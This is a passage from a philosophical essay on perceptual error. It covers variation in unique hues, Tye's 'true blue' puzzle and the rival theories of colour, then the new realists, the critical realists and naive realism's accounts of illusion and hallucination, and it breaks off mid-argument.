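| 517 nm | 2 |

*On the Nature of Unique Hues* (Mollon and Jordan, 1997) describes a larger sample of 97 men, whose settings averaged 511 nanometres with a standard deviation of 13. In a 1990 study by Schefrin and Werner, which Allen discusses, settings ranged from 488 to 536 nanometres for pure green and from 465 to 495 for pure blue. The ranges overlap, so a light that looks pure green to one person can look pure blue to another.

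Allen gives reasons not to be too impressed by these figures. People are poor at telling wavelengths apart in much of the green region, so a large difference in wavelength may be a small difference in colour. In one experiment that allowed for this, the variation between people was only about one and a half times the variation within each person across repeated trials. Green is also an extreme case. In Schefrin and Werner's study, the settings for pure yellow covered only 7 per cent of the spectrum, compared with 16 per cent for pure green.

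People may also agree better about ordinary objects than about laboratory lights. Mollon and Jordan found that men with light irises chose shorter wavelengths for pure green, and they suggest that pigment inside the eye may be responsible. Two people whose eyes filter light differently could both have learned to see the same leaf as pure green. Because the leaf reflects a broad mix of wavelengths, it stimulates the cones in different proportions in one person's eyes than in the other's, so each would need a different single wavelength to reproduce the leaf's effect.

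Mollon and Jordan describe a nineteenth-century observer, Dr Sulzer, whose two eyes differed by 10 nanometres in the wavelength of light that looked pure yellow. When he looked at a set of coloured papers, however, he chose the same one as pure yellow with each eye. This is only one case, but it shows that a disagreement about lights need not carry over to surfaces.

### When two normal observers disagree

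Some disagreement about surfaces remains. In 2006 the philosopher Michael Tye used it to pose a puzzle, which Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin set out in *True Colors*. John and Jane both have normal colour vision and are looking at the same coloured chip in the same good light. The chip looks "true blue", meaning pure blue, to John, but blue tinged with green to Jane. It seems that nothing can be both colours, so John and Jane can't both be right. But it seems arbitrary to choose between them, and implausible that both are wrong.

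The main theories of colour give different verdicts on John and Jane, and also on the visitor.

| What a colour is | Who is wrong about the chip | Is the visitor wrong about the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| A physical property, such as a type of reflectance | At least one of them | Yes, because the lamp does not change the wall's reflectance |
| A disposition to look a certain way to normal people in normal conditions | It depends on who counts as normal | Yes, because the wall would look white in daylight |
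| A relation to a perceiver and the circumstances | Neither | Not about the colour it has for the visitor under the lamp |
| Nothing that physical objects have | Both | Yes, but so is anyone who sees it as white |

#### Colour as a physical property

Tye thinks colours are physical, so he has to say that John or Jane is wrong. He considers whether one of their colour systems is not working as it evolved to. But he doubts this, because human colour vision evolved in many kinds of light and against many backgrounds, so there may be no single set of conditions it is adapted to.

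Tye preferred to say that evolution equipped people to detect broad colours such as blue, but not fine shades such as pure blue. On this view, John and Jane both correctly see that the chip is blue, but at most one of them is right about the shade, and only by luck. "God knows which hue chip 527 is," he wrote, "but we may very well never know."

Cohen and colleagues reply that normal people disagree about broad colours too. They cite a study in which people sorted 34 samples into eight colour categories. Seven samples were called blue by at least one person, but only two of the seven reached 80 per cent agreement, and each of the seven was put in another category at least once.

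Tye answered that such people may be missing something without getting anything wrong. Suppose an orange surface looks orange to John and red to Jane. If being orange is being both reddish and yellowish, Jane sees the red but fails to see the yellow. Tye thus treats her error as ignorance, as the Prābhākaras did with the shell and the silver. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"*, point out that Tye had said normal people reliably detect orange, and someone who fails to see the yellow does not. His answer also fails if the surface looks *pure* red to Jane, because then it looks to her as if there is no yellow in it.

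Byrne and Hilbert (2007), in *Truest blue*, think there is no puzzle. If the chip is pure blue, Jane is misperceiving it, and misperception of fine shades is widespread. Allen calculates that, on this view, about 90 per cent of normal people are wrong about where pure green lies, even if it lies exactly at the average setting. Such widespread error need not be absurd, since most watches are also slightly wrong.

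But while we can check a watch against a better clock, measuring the chip's reflectance doesn't settle whether John or Jane sees its color correctly. Cohen and colleagues ask what would make John right and Jane wrong. Byrne and Hilbert answer that the chip is the way John sees it and not the way Jane sees it. Cohen and colleagues object that this only restates the question, and I think they have a point. Physics gives no reason to say that one type of reflectance, and not a slightly different one, is pure blue, and different types look pure blue to John and Jane. Perhaps their experiences represent different properties, in which case both could be right. To rule this out, a physicalist needs a theory of what gives an experience its content, and Byrne and Hilbert say they find none of the existing theories convincing.

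*Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* concludes, more modestly, that someone who thinks colours are objective should accept that objects can be blue but deny that there are any pure hues. This view implies that John is wrong to see the chip as pure blue, but it leaves open whether Jane is right to see a tinge of green.

#### Colour as a disposition

Many philosophers read Locke as a dispositionalist. On a simple version of the view, to be yellow is to be disposed to look yellow to typical people in daylight. This definition supplies the standard that Locke left out, and it gives the right result for the visitor.

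It also allows a precise account of what people ordinarily get wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Johnston holds that ordinary thought about colour includes the belief that just seeing a colour fully reveals its nature, which he calls Revelation. No property satisfies both Revelation and all our other central beliefs about colour, so Johnston rejects Revelation but still holds that colours exist, as dispositions. His view resembles Locke's, except that the ordinary mistake is about what seeing reveals rather than about resemblance.

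Byrne and Hilbert object that square things are disposed to look square, but nobody concludes that being square *is* a disposition to look square. Their question, which they call Berkeley's Challenge, is why a theory of colour should mention perceivers if a theory of shape does not. The earlier comparison suggests an answer. Being square also affects how a thing fits, rolls and measures, whereas the reflectances of yellow things are united only by how those things look. This gives dispositionalism a stronger motivation than Byrne and Hilbert allow, but doesn't prove it, because perceivers might be needed to pick out a property that does not itself depend on them.

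Dispositionalism does little to settle the dispute between John and Jane, since both are typical perceivers. If "typical" means average, whoever is further from the average is wrong only because other people have different eyes. If "typical" covers everyone who passes the tests, the chip is disposed to look pure blue to some typical people and not to others, and may have no exact shade.

#### Colour as relative to perceivers

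Relationalists, including Cohen and McLaughlin, say that John and Jane are both right. On their view, the chip is pure blue for John in these circumstances and greenish blue for Jane, and the two don't conflict, just as a coat can be too large for one person and too small for another. Colour pluralists, such as Mark Kalderon, also say that both are right, but because the chip has several colours at once and each person sees one of them. Nunn similarly held that the buttercup really had every shade it showed.

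Relationalism has more trouble with the visitor. The wall is yellow for the visitor under the lamp, so the experience seems to be correct, even though it would ordinarily count as an illusion. A relationalist can say that the visitor is wrong to expect the wall to be yellow for people in daylight too. But that puts the error back into judgement, and the person who screwed in the bulb sees a yellow-looking wall without making any error. Anyone who thinks that the wall *looks* some way that it isn't will find this unsatisfying.

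Both people could also be right if they apply the word "green" by different standards. Mario Gómez-Torrente compares "green" with "hot". Water at 35 degrees may be hot by one person's standard and not by another's, although its temperature is an objective fact. Hansen points out that people with different standards for "hot" still agree about which of two baths is *hotter*, but someone whose pure green is at 500 nanometres will call that light greener than one at 510, and someone whose pure green is at 510 will say the opposite.

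Hansen proposes that "greener" combines two objective scales, one from green to blue and the other from green to yellow, and that people weight them differently. People can disagree in the same way about which of two athletes is bigger if one is taller and the other heavier. This may well explain how John and Jane can both speak truly. But the chip would look different to them even if they said nothing, so we still need to know whether either *experience* is wrong.

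#### No colours at all

Eliminativists hold that physical objects have no colours, so John and Jane are both wrong. Hardin takes this view, and the vision scientist Stephen Palmer comes close to it when he calls colour a psychological property of visual experiences. Palmer's wording risks implying that experiences are themselves coloured, but as Byrne and Hilbert point out, an experience *of* red is no more red than the word "red" is. The safer version of eliminativism holds that nothing at all is coloured, including experiences.

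The main argument for this view is that a tomato's reflectance and microscopic structure fully explain why it looks red, so there is no need to posit redness as a further property. Someone who thinks that redness *is* a type of reflectance can accept all of this. The argument is stronger against people who think colour is something beyond the physical properties of a surface.

Colour vision would then be a case of reliable misrepresentation, always false but in a regular way that helps people find ripe fruit. An eliminativist still has to explain why the visitor is worse off than someone who sees the wall in daylight. One reply, which borrows the Buddhist distinction between everyday and ultimate truth, is that "white" is the right answer for everyday purposes because the wall is disposed to look white in daylight. A dispositionalist calls that same disposition being white, so the two sides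 agree about the wall and the visitor's mistake, and differ mainly over whether to call the disposition a colour.

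## Monistic realism and why error embarrasses it

Most theories of colour that descend from Locke deny that a wall has all the qualities it appears to have. In July 1910 six American philosophers, Edwin Holt, William Pepperell Montague, Ralph Barton Perry, Walter Pitkin, Walter Marvin and Edward Spaulding, published a joint programme that restored those qualities to objects. They called themselves new realists, and they defended monistic realism at length in *The New Realism* (Holt, Marvin and colleagues, 1912). They held that things exist whether or not anyone knows them, and that someone who perceives a thing has the thing itself before them, not a mental copy.

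Holt held that a rose is really red, just as it looks, and that consciousness is out among the things perceived, not inside the skull. He compared the nervous system to a searchlight playing over a landscape, which picks out a group of objects without moving them. For Holt, a mind is likewise the group of things a nervous system is responding to. Perry concluded that the contents of a mind are not private. According to Passmore, Perry thought that remembering London consists of a brain state, one's past dealings with London, and London itself, all of which other people could in principle observe.

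In Britain, T. P. Nunn and Samuel Alexander had reached similar views, and both published papers in 1910 with the Aristotelian Society in London. *The Emergence of Analytic Philosophy and a Controversy at the Aristotelian Society* (Nasim, 2014) describes how philosophers there argued about the external world for nearly two decades. Nunn thought that even pain is outside the mind, because it puts obstacles in our path just as a material object does.

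### Why they wanted no go-between

The new realists thought that placing ideas between the perceiver and the world leads to idealism, and that idealism leads to solipsism. If people perceive only their own ideas, the world behind those ideas explains nothing, and Berkeley rejected it. But he still believed in other minds. *The New Realism and the Old* points out that he was not entitled to this belief, since people know their neighbours' minds, like their neighbours' bodies, only through their own experience. If things depend on the person who knows them, then the neighbours also depend on that person.

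They also replied directly to the idealists. Perry pointed out that nobody can give an example of a thing they are not thinking of, because giving the example involves thinking of it. He called this the ego-centric predicament. It limits the examples people can give, but it does not show that things depend on thought. Montague added that the word "idea" can mean either the act of perceiving or the thing perceived. The act of perceiving a table cannot exist without a mind, but it does not follow that the table needs one too. He compared knowing a thing to pointing at it, which does not change the thing.

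These replies are good, but they show only that things can exist without being known. Broad accepted that and still believed in sense-data. To show that people perceive the things themselves, the new realists had to explain what happens when someone perceives a thing wrongly, a problem Montague called their first and greatest.

### The dilemma

Suppose two people look at a white wall in daylight, and one of them is wearing yellow glasses. The person with the glasses sees a yellow expanse, and the other sees a white one. If each of them directly perceives the surface of the wall, and the surface is just as it appears, then it is yellow all over and white all over at the same time, which seems impossible.

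A realist could avoid this by denying that the wall is coloured, as Locke did. But then what each person directly perceives has a colour and the wall has none, so they don't directly perceive the wall or any part of it. Saying that they still perceive the wall's shape doesn't help much, because they see its shape only as the outline of a coloured area.

Nunn kept all the colours in the thing, as with the buttercup, and he treated heat the same way. On his view, a hot object has many hotnesses, spread out in the space around it. Its heat is greater close up than at a distance, and greater for a chilled hand than for a warm one. People pick one of these hotnesses as *the* temperature because they could not cope with so much complexity.

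Holt defended the same idea for shape. The philosopher Durant Drake had objected that if every view of a tree belongs to the tree, the world contains a million trees that nobody can combine into one. Holt answered that a tree really has countless geometrical projections, and that only someone who thinks of objects as solid little bricks would find this odd. A penny can be round and also project an ellipse towards someone standing to one side. The two shapes do not conflict, because the ellipse belongs to the penny relative to that person's position.

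If colours work like this, the wall can be yellow through the glasses and white without them. This removes the contradiction, but it also means the person in glasses sees the wall correctly. As with relational theories of colour, any error then lies in judgement rather than perception.

The proposal also requires an object that has all these appearances. The elliptical appearances of a penny seen at an angle can belong to the penny, but someone who hallucinates a churchyard is not seeing an unusual aspect of a real churchyard.

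### Cameras and thermometers

In an essay for the joint book, Holt tried to deal with every kind of error. He sorted errors into those of space, time, secondary quality and thought. For the first three, he looked for mindless devices that do what the senses do.

Someone who presses on one eyeball sees double, and idealists thought the mind created the second image. Holt replied that a stereoscopic camera always produces two images, and that a person who is blind in one eye doesn't see double when they press on an eyeball, however creative their mind is. A badly cast lens also distorts things, just as an astigmatic eye does.

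Holt treated errors of time the same way. People can see a star long after it has ceased to exist, which is a problem for anyone who says that the star itself is before them. Holt observed that a photographic plate registers the star just as late. He also offered his opponents a better example. During a lapse of attention lasting up to about half a second, the senses can receive several stimuli that the person notices only afterwards, in reverse order. Holt said that the same thing happens with a bundle of delayed telegrams.

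For secondary qualities, he returned to Locke's bowl of water. If someone warms one thermometer, chills another and puts both in the bowl, the first will register the water as cold and the second as hot.

These comparisons show that a distorted, doubled or delayed image is no evidence that a mind has been at work, because purely physical systems produce such images all the time. Holt went further and claimed that a photograph is actually part of the object photographed, citing the way astronomers call a photograph of a spectrum "the spectrum". This takes a manner of speaking too literally, since someone who burns a photograph of a bridge has not burnt any of the bridge.

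It is also doubtful that the devices make mistakes. The warmed thermometer falls in the water, and at each moment its reading is roughly its own temperature. It misleads only someone who takes an early reading for the temperature of the water. After a few minutes the two thermometers agree. In Cummins's terms, the reading has no target to get wrong until someone uses it to find out the water's temperature. Holt knew that his comparisons left something out. He conceded that the serious objection was about taking a distorted image to be the real object, rather than about the distortion itself, and he put off his answer until later in the essay.

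### Colours as rapid successions

First he had to account for colours and sounds, including those in dreams. He had to explain how a realist could believe that the colours someone sees while asleep "in a box no bigger than his coffin" are real.

Holt's answer starts from touch. If someone taps your skin slowly, you can count the taps. At about three taps a second, counting becomes difficult and you begin to feel a new quality, roughness. A bare sense of succession lasts until about 600 taps a second, and as the rate rises further, the roughness gives way to smoothness. Similarly, thuds become a musical note when they come fast enough, and a flickering light looks steady at about 60 or 70 flashes a second.

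Holt thought that roughness is the number of taps in a given time, which we still perceive when we can no longer tell one tap from the next. He called this number the density of the succession and proposed that every secondary quality is a density of this kind. Red would be the density of a succession much too fast for anyone to notice its parts. Since light also has a frequency, the density we perceive as red could be outside us, where the rose is.

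This required nerves to carry the right frequencies. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller held that the quality of a sensation depends on which nerve is active, so anything that excites the optic nerve produces a sensation of light. But physiologists had found no difference in kind between the impulses in different nerves, and Holt inferred that the impulses must differ in rate. He cited the physiologist Charles Sherrington's report that nerves could follow 500 stimuli a second, and evidence of a recovery period short enough to allow about 1,000. Other experiments suggested that people locate low-pitched sounds by comparing the timing of the waves at their two ears, which would require the nerves of hearing to preserve that timing.

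#### The numbers

Visible light oscillates between about 4 × 10¹⁴ and 7.5 × 10¹⁴ times a second. At 1,000 impulses a second, a nerve is too slow for the reddest light by a factor of

(4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 10³ = 4 × 10¹¹.

Red light oscillates four hundred billion times between one nerve impulse and the next. Holt allowed that nerves might be faster than anyone had yet measured, but the difference was too large for better instruments to eliminate.

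In one place Holt says only that the nerve's frequency must be *proportioned* to that of light. This is arithmetically possible because the highest visible frequency is less than twice the lowest, so a nerve could fire 400 times a second for red and 750 for violet. But a nerve firing 400 times a second does not have the same density as red light. Its rate would be a code for the light's frequency, and Holt's theory was supposed to do without such stand-ins.

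Holt also relied on A. A. Meisling's suggestion that the cones of the eye resonate to light, as a wireless mast does to radio waves. This was believed partly because decades of searching had found no light-sensitive pigment in the cones. Cones do contain such pigments, and in 1964 two American teams measured which wavelengths each of the three types absorbs by shining tiny beams of light through single cones from human and monkey eyes. When a pigment molecule absorbs light, it changes shape and starts a chain of chemical reactions. The cone's signal does not oscillate in step with the light and, as we saw, does not record which wavelength the cone absorbed. Metamers are a further difficulty, since they look alike despite their different frequencies.

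Holt's account fits hearing better. Fibres in the auditory nerve fire in time with low notes, and a group of them firing in turn can match a few thousand vibrations a second. But people can hear notes of up to about 20,000 vibrations a second, and hearing the high ones depends on which fibres are active, much as Müller's followers had supposed.

Montague raised a different objection in the appendix to the joint book. He thought packing impulses more closely together would make a sensation more intense, not change its quality. Physiology has mostly supported him. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian recorded impulses from single nerve fibres and found that a stronger stimulus makes a fibre fire faster.

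Holt said in a footnote that realism could be true without this theory, and he was right, because colours could be in things even if nerves signalled them by a code. But his explanation of hallucinated colour fails without the theory. He had said that a dreamer's red is as real as any other red because the nervous system can generate the same density on its own, but no nervous system can generate the frequency of red light.

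### Being without reality

Holt's answer to the postponed objection has three parts. The first is that an image in the mind contains no assertion. It is simply there, like a stone or a number. If the person who has the image also thinks "that is a real churchyard", this thought is a proposition, separate from the image, and only propositions can be true or false.

Second, Holt distinguished being from reality. A realist says that whatever people perceive *is*, and is as it is, but that not all of it is real. The hallucinated churchyard has being, as do false propositions and unreal numbers, and none of these is mental just because it is unreal. Holt wrote, "As to what reality is, I take no great interest," but when pressed, he guessed that it might be some very comprehensive system of related things. On Passmore's reading, this makes the difference between real and unreal a matter of convention,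 since we call a perception real if we choose to admit it to the system. Russell joked that only some perceptions get into a thing's official biography.

Finally, Holt held that every error is a contradiction. A person meets with error when they find both that A is B and that the same A is not B. Holt denied that contradictions occur only in minds. If two waves meet at a particle, the law of one implies that the particle moves up, the law of the other implies that it moves down, and the particle stays still. No particle moves both up and down at once, just as nobody can picture a round square, but opposing propositions about particles occur throughout nature.

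The wave example is not convincing. Each law describes how a wave would move the particle if nothing else acted on it, so both can be true of a particle that stays still. Montague likewise refused to count opposing forces as contradictions.

A deeper problem is that contradiction is symmetric. The visitor to the lamplit room has just one belief about the wall's colour, and it conflicts with none of the visitor's other beliefs. Holt could say that it conflicts with the proposition that the wall is white, which also has being, but that proposition conflicts equally with the visitor's belief that the wall is yellow. To conclude that the visitor is wrong, we need to know which of the two agrees with the wall as it really is. Holt mentions that people may for some reason prefer one proposition to another, and a theory of error ought to give that reason.

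### Lovejoy's objection and the mirror

In a 1911 paper, which Holt quotes, Arthur Lovejoy challenged the new realists to explain hallucination. Suppose that someone hallucinates a churchyard in what other people can see is an empty field. While the hallucination lasts, the churchyard is as good an object as anything else the person perceives. On recovering, the person decides that it was unreal and that the others saw what was truly there. Lovejoy thought that people get the idea of something existing *only for consciousness* by making corrections like this. The new realists presumably did not believe that one region of space could be both full and empty, so they had to explain what the churchyard was when the person saw it.

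Holt replied that mirrors produce the same situation every day. A vase in front of a mirror appears behind the mirror, perhaps in a place that a cupboard already occupies, and nobody concludes that the reflected vase is mental. In his view the reflection consists of parts of the vase. It has the vase's colours and its shape, in reverse, but not its weight. These parts can occupy the same place as another object, although a whole vase cannot. He suggested that the hallucinated churchyard occupies a space of this kind, as objective as the space in a mirror.

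The reply shows that something can appear in a place that something else occupies without the appearance being mental, but not that one place can be both full and empty. Nothing vase-like is behind the mirror. The mirror reflects light so that it reaches the eye *as if* from there, and film placed behind the mirror would record no vase. If the churchyard is like the vase, it only appeared to be in the field. Lovejoy could accept this and ask again what appeared.

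Reflections also differ from hallucinations in two ways. First, a reflection has an original, while a hallucinated churchyard may have none. Holt can call the shape and colours behind the mirror parts of the vase because they belong to a real vase in front of it. Second, anyone who stands in the right place can see or photograph the reflection, but nobody else can find a place from which to see the churchyard. This privacy does not prove that the churchyard is mental, but it does suggest that the explanation lies in the person who sees it, which is not the case with a reflection.

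Alexander noticed this second difference. In *Illusion and Ideas*, a chapter of *Space, Time and Deity* (1920), he says that someone looking at a reflection can see the mirror as well as the face, but that in an illusion the mind carries its own mirror, which the person does not see.

In Alexander's own theory, what appears in an illusion exists elsewhere in the world. A piece of grey paper on a red background looks green by contrast, and Alexander held that the mind selects green that exists elsewhere and puts it in the wrong place. He compared this to an experiment in his study. When he held up a pencil and closed one eye, it lined up with one Japanese pot on his bookcase, and when he closed the other eye, it lined up with a different pot. With both eyes open, he saw the two pots in the same place. In an illusion, he wrote, "the mind squints at things". Because he thought illusions consist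 of parts of the real world in the wrong order, he had no need for a realm of things that have being without reality.

This is close to the Nyāya theory of the shell and the silver, and the same objection applies. Green and the paper both exist, but the green *on this paper* that the person seems to see exists nowhere. Alexander admitted that the mind does the rearranging. In that case, some of what the person directly perceives is not part of the mind-independent world, at least not as they perceive it. It is also unclear how the mind could perceive the distant green. Alexander compared this to turning round and seeing something green behind you, but turning round lets light from the green thing reach your eyes, whereas the person looking at the grey paper need not be receiving light from anything green.

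### Montague and the simplest cause

Montague made a similar objection to Holt, saying that unreal things are "sterile of consequences". A straight stick in water can affect the eye as a bent stick would, but a nonexistent bent stick cannot affect anything. Holt had defined a mind as whatever a nervous system responds to, and it is hard to see how a nervous system could respond to an unreal churchyard. Montague therefore looked for the cause of an error among real things.

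In his chapter of the joint book, Montague distinguished the external object, the state it produces in the brain, and the object that the person perceives. He held that a brain state points beyond itself to its possible causes, much as a word points to what it means, and that being conscious of something consists in this pointing. Because different causes can produce the same brain state, he proposed that the person perceives whichever event would *most simply* have caused it. If that event happened, the person perceives it as it is. If something else produced the brain state, the person perceives an event that never happened, which is an error.

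Under the yellow lamp, the visitor's brain is in a state whose simplest cause would be a yellow wall. The actual cause is a white wall lit by the lamp, so the visitor perceives a yellow wall that does not exist. This explanation does not require any surface to be both yellow and white, or anything unreal to act on the brain.

Montague also explained why people are not wrong more often. A square table seen from an angle projects a lopsided shape onto the retina, but the brain uses traces of earlier dealings with tables to correct the distortion. Errors arise when something distorts the signal on its way to the brain and the brain fails to correct it, as with the stick, or when the brain itself introduces the distortion, as in a bad inference. Persistent errors of the second kind are delusions.

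This account of error is better than Holt's because it identifies which party is wrong and explains why. It also allows target and content to differ, since the target can be the actual cause while the simplest possible cause supplies the content.

However, Montague did not say how to measure simplicity. The simplest cause of a lopsided image on the retina seems to be a lopsided table. To get the right answer, he has to count the brain's past experience as part of the state whose cause we are looking for. But then the "simplest" cause may be whichever one the brain has come to treat as the cause, and the theory was meant to explain how a brain treats anything as a cause.

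Pitkin raised another problem in the appendix. Seeing the sun involves a long chain of causes, from the sun through the light in space to the eye and the optic nerve. He asked why the person sees the sun and not a light wave two inches from the retina. He argued that the nearest cause is always the simplest, and that people never perceive it. Royce's prisoner had the same difficulty with the lantern. Hallucinations make it worse. Montague said that they begin inside the body, so their actual cause is not a suitable target, because someone who hallucinates a churchyard is not wrong about a disturbance in their own brain.

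It is also unclear how much monistic realism is left in Montague's theory. The object perceived is identical with the real one when perception goes well, but when it goes badly, the object perceived does not exist and so can't be identical with any real thing. Holt objected that brain states merely respond and do not point to anything, and he denied that error is usually a matter of distortion. Montague answered that Holt had never explained what a "specific response" was. By then, Holt and Montague had the two leading theories of error in the new realism, and each man's closest ally rejected his theory.

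### The critical realists

Some realists concluded that the mistake was identifying the thing perceived with what appears. In *Critical Realism*, Sellars (1916) argued that people can know a thing without the thing itself being present in their experience. In 1920, seven philosophers, including Sellars, Lovejoy and Drake, published a joint volume, *Essays in Critical Realism*.

The critical realists agreed with the new realists that people perceive physical things and do not infer them from ideas. But they separated the thing from the *datum*, the set of characteristics that appear to the perceiver. To perceive a wall is to take certain characteristics to be those of the wall. The person perceives the wall itself, and the datum is how the person takes the wall to be.

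A. K. Rogers wrote the chapter on error. In his view, someone who perceives or thinks of a thing assigns a character, which he called an essence, to something that exists independently. The person is right if the thing has that character. They are wrong if they assign the wrong character to a real thing, as the visitor does with the wall, or if they assign a character to something they wrongly suppose exists, as someone taken in by a hallucinated churchyard does.

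This answers Lovejoy's question without appealing to mirrors. The person took an empty field to contain a churchyard. The account also avoids the dilemma about the wall, because two people can assign different colours to one surface without the surface having both. Unlike Broad, Rogers does not have to posit something yellow when a white wall looks yellow.

The new realists could object that critical realism had brought back the intermediary between perceiver and object under another name. Critical realists could answer that an essence is no more an object between a person and the wall than the meaning of "yellow" is an object between a speaker and the wall. But the critical realists disagreed about what the datum is. Rogers, Drake, George Santayana and C. A. Strong held that it is only an essence, a universal such as yellowness, which does not exist at any place or time. Sellars, Lovejoy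 and James Pratt thought that it belongs to an existing mental state.

If the datum is only a universal, the theory, like intentionalism, has trouble distinguishing seeing a wall as yellow from merely thinking that it is yellow. If the datum characterises a mental state, that could explain the difference, but then it seems that either the state is yellow, as sense-data were said to be, or it only represents yellow, and the theory still has to explain how.

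Rogers's definition also assumes that the visitor has assigned yellow to *this* wall. Critical realists tended to explain this by the visitor's bodily response to the wall, such as turning towards it, walking up to it and reaching out to touch it. This is close to Holt's idea that a person perceives whatever their nervous system responds to. But Holt also insisted that things are just as people perceive them, which left no room for a mismatch. On the critical realists' view, the response can pick out the wall while the yellow comes from somewhere else. They still had to explain what makes the visitor's state, which a white wall produced, assign yellow to that wall.

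## Naive realism and other direct theories since the 1960s

Naive realists avoid this question by denying that the visitor's experience assigns anything to the wall. On their view, seeing a white wall in daylight is a relation to the wall and its whiteness. This relation doesn't represent the wall, just as a handshake doesn't represent the other person's hand. Unlike the new realists, they do not hold that whatever people seem to perceive is out in the world, so they need another account of hallucination and illusion.

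### Two states that seem alike

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. M. Hinton suggested in 1967 that "I seem to see a flash of light" might mean only "either I see a flash of light, or I am having that illusion". On this reading, the speaker says that one of the two is happening and leaves open which. Most philosophers assumed instead that the words describe an experience common to seeing a flash and hallucinating one. Disjunctivism gets its name from such "either ... or" statements.

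Paul Snowdon, who went on to develop disjunctivism, pointed out that the "either/or" wording settles little, since "either 2 or an odd prime" picks out exactly the prime numbers, which do have something in common. Hinton's more important point was that failing to notice a difference is not the same as noticing a similarity. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, recall J. L. Austin's example of a bar of soap that looks just like a lemon. They add that people who hallucinate a churchyard cannot tell that they are not seeing one, but it does not follow that people who see a churchyard cannot tell that they are.

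This shows that naive realism is compatible with hallucination, but gives no reason to accept the theory. M. G. F. Martin, its most influential defender, argues that it best describes how experience seems to people when they reflect on it. Byrne and Green have recently replied that the common-sense view is only that people see things without first seeing something mental, which representationalists also accept. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2025), in *Scientific or Naïve?*, note that it is an empirical assumption that people share one common-sense conception of vision and that direct realism captures it. If common sense does not support naive realism, it matters more whether naive realists can explain error without making their theory much less plausible.

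### The brain state that both share

Suppose a scientist records a person's brain state while the person sees a churchyard, and later reproduces that state in a laboratory, causing the person to hallucinate a churchyard. Howard Robinson argued that the two experiences are of the same kind, because the same immediate cause must have the same kind of effect. The laboratory contains no churchyard, so on his argument a churchyard cannot be part of either experience.

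Martin rejects this principle. He holds that the churchyard is part of the perception itself as well as one of its causes. The same arm movement is a handshake only when there is another hand to shake, and likewise the brain state is not enough for seeing a churchyard if there isn't one.

However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Martin saw that his opponents could run the argument in reverse. A hallucination of a churchyard does not need a real one, so the brain state seems to be enough for it. The same brain state occurs when the person really sees the churchyard, so the same kind of event as the hallucination should occur then too. Suppose that event is a representation of a churchyard, and that this explains why there seems to be a churchyard in front of the person. Then it explains this equally well when they really see one, which leaves nothing for the churchyard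 itself to explain. Philosophers call this the screening-off problem.

Martin accepts that the two cases share something, but he describes it in purely negative terms. He says that all there is to how the laboratory hallucination seems is that it cannot be distinguished through introspection from seeing a churchyard. Seeing a churchyard trivially has this feature too, since it cannot be distinguished from itself. But the shared feature has its effects only because genuine perception has them.

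A forged banknote is a useful comparison. Shopkeepers accept it because they can't tell it from a real one. This is also true of real notes, but being real money still helps explain why shopkeepers accept them, since they accept forgeries only because they accept real notes.

I think this meets the objection, but it leaves Martin with very little to say about hallucination. The forgery's paper and ink explain why shopkeepers cannot spot it, and we can describe both without mentioning real money. Similarly, one would expect a hallucination to have some character of its own that explains why people confuse it with seeing. Martin denies this. He thinks the expectation treats introspection as a kind of inner sight that detects features of experiences, a model he rejects.

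Susanna Siegel objected that a dog cannot introspect, so it cannot know that it is not seeing a tomato, but it does not follow that the dog is hallucinating one. Martin answered that he means what introspection can reveal, not what a particular creature can work out, just as we can call something invisible without commenting on anyone's eyesight. But it is hard to say what introspection could reveal about a dog's experience without saying what that experience is like.

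William Fish offers a slightly more positive account. He says that a hallucination of a churchyard is a mental state with the effects that seeing a churchyard would have had, such as the belief that one sees a churchyard. In a dog, the effects may be purely behavioural. On this account a hallucination may have no conscious character at all, which many people will find harder to believe than anything the sense-datum theorists said. Martin and Fish can both say that a person deceived by a hallucination has a false belief about what is there, without having to say that the experience misrepresents anything.

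### Brewer on the two lines

Bill Brewer explains illusion in terms of the object and the circumstances in which someone sees it. He proposes that a thing looks F, from a given viewpoint and in given conditions, if it has "visually relevant similarities" with standard examples of F things. These include similarities in how the things reflect and transmit light, and in how the visual system, given its evolution and training, responds to that light. A white piece of chalk in red light looks red because it is relevantly like a standard piece of red chalk, and the wall under the lamp looks yellow because it is relevantly like a yellow wall.

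Brewer explains the Müller-Lyer illusion in terms of distance. The angle a line takes up in someone's view depends roughly on its length divided by its distance. If both lines are 10 centimetres long and the page is 50 centimetres away, the ratio for each is 0.2. An 11-centimetre line at 55 centimetres has the same ratio, so in this respect the drawing matches a pair of unequal lines with the longer one slightly farther away. The fins are misleading signs of depth. Fins that splay outwards look like the edges of a floor and ceiling meeting the far corner of a room, so the line between them resembles the longer, more distant one.

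Someone who does not know the trick may notice this resemblance and judge that the lines are unequal. After measuring them, the person still sees the resemblance but, as in Travis's account, is no longer misled by it.

Boyd Millar, in *Naïve Realism and Illusion*, points out that two equal lines at the *same* distance also take up equal angles, so the angles do not suggest that the lines are unequal. Brewer's explanation must therefore rest entirely on the depth cues, but the illusion persists when circles replace the fins. Brewer can appeal instead to similarities in how the visual system responds, which could cover the circles as well. But then he, like Travis, must explain why such a response does not represent the lines as unequal. Green and Byrne (2023), in *Whither naive realism?*, also conclude that Brewer's account fails.

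An older explanation of the illusion might serve him better. The figure with splayed fins really is longer from tip to tip, and perhaps people fail to separate the line from the whole figure. They would then be responding to a real difference in length but wrongly attributing it to the line. Phillips (2016) argues more generally in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions* that an empirically grounded model of illusion can suit naive realists. But an explanation that works for this drawing need not work for the yellow-looking wall.

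Millar also denies that seeing a misleading look is enough for an illusion. A tilted penny shares a look with an ellipse, and people can notice this while still seeing that the penny is round. He compares this to hearing James, who speaks with an Australian accent but is not Australian. Someone who hears the accent has made no mistake until they conclude that he is Australian. Brewer could agree and say the mistake lies in the conclusion, but Millar thinks naive realists cannot do this without weakening their position.

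### Why illusions are harder than hallucinations

Millar's argument uses a circular disc that looks elliptical because the viewer is looking through a distorting lens without knowing it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The viewer sees the disc itself, and sees some of its properties, such as its colour, as they are.
2. Every reason for thinking that accurate perception is direct contact with things applies equally to these accurate parts of the experience.
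3. The inaccurate part cannot be a different kind of state, because people see a thing's shape by seeing where its colour ends.
4. So the whole experience must consist in awareness of the disc and properties that it has.
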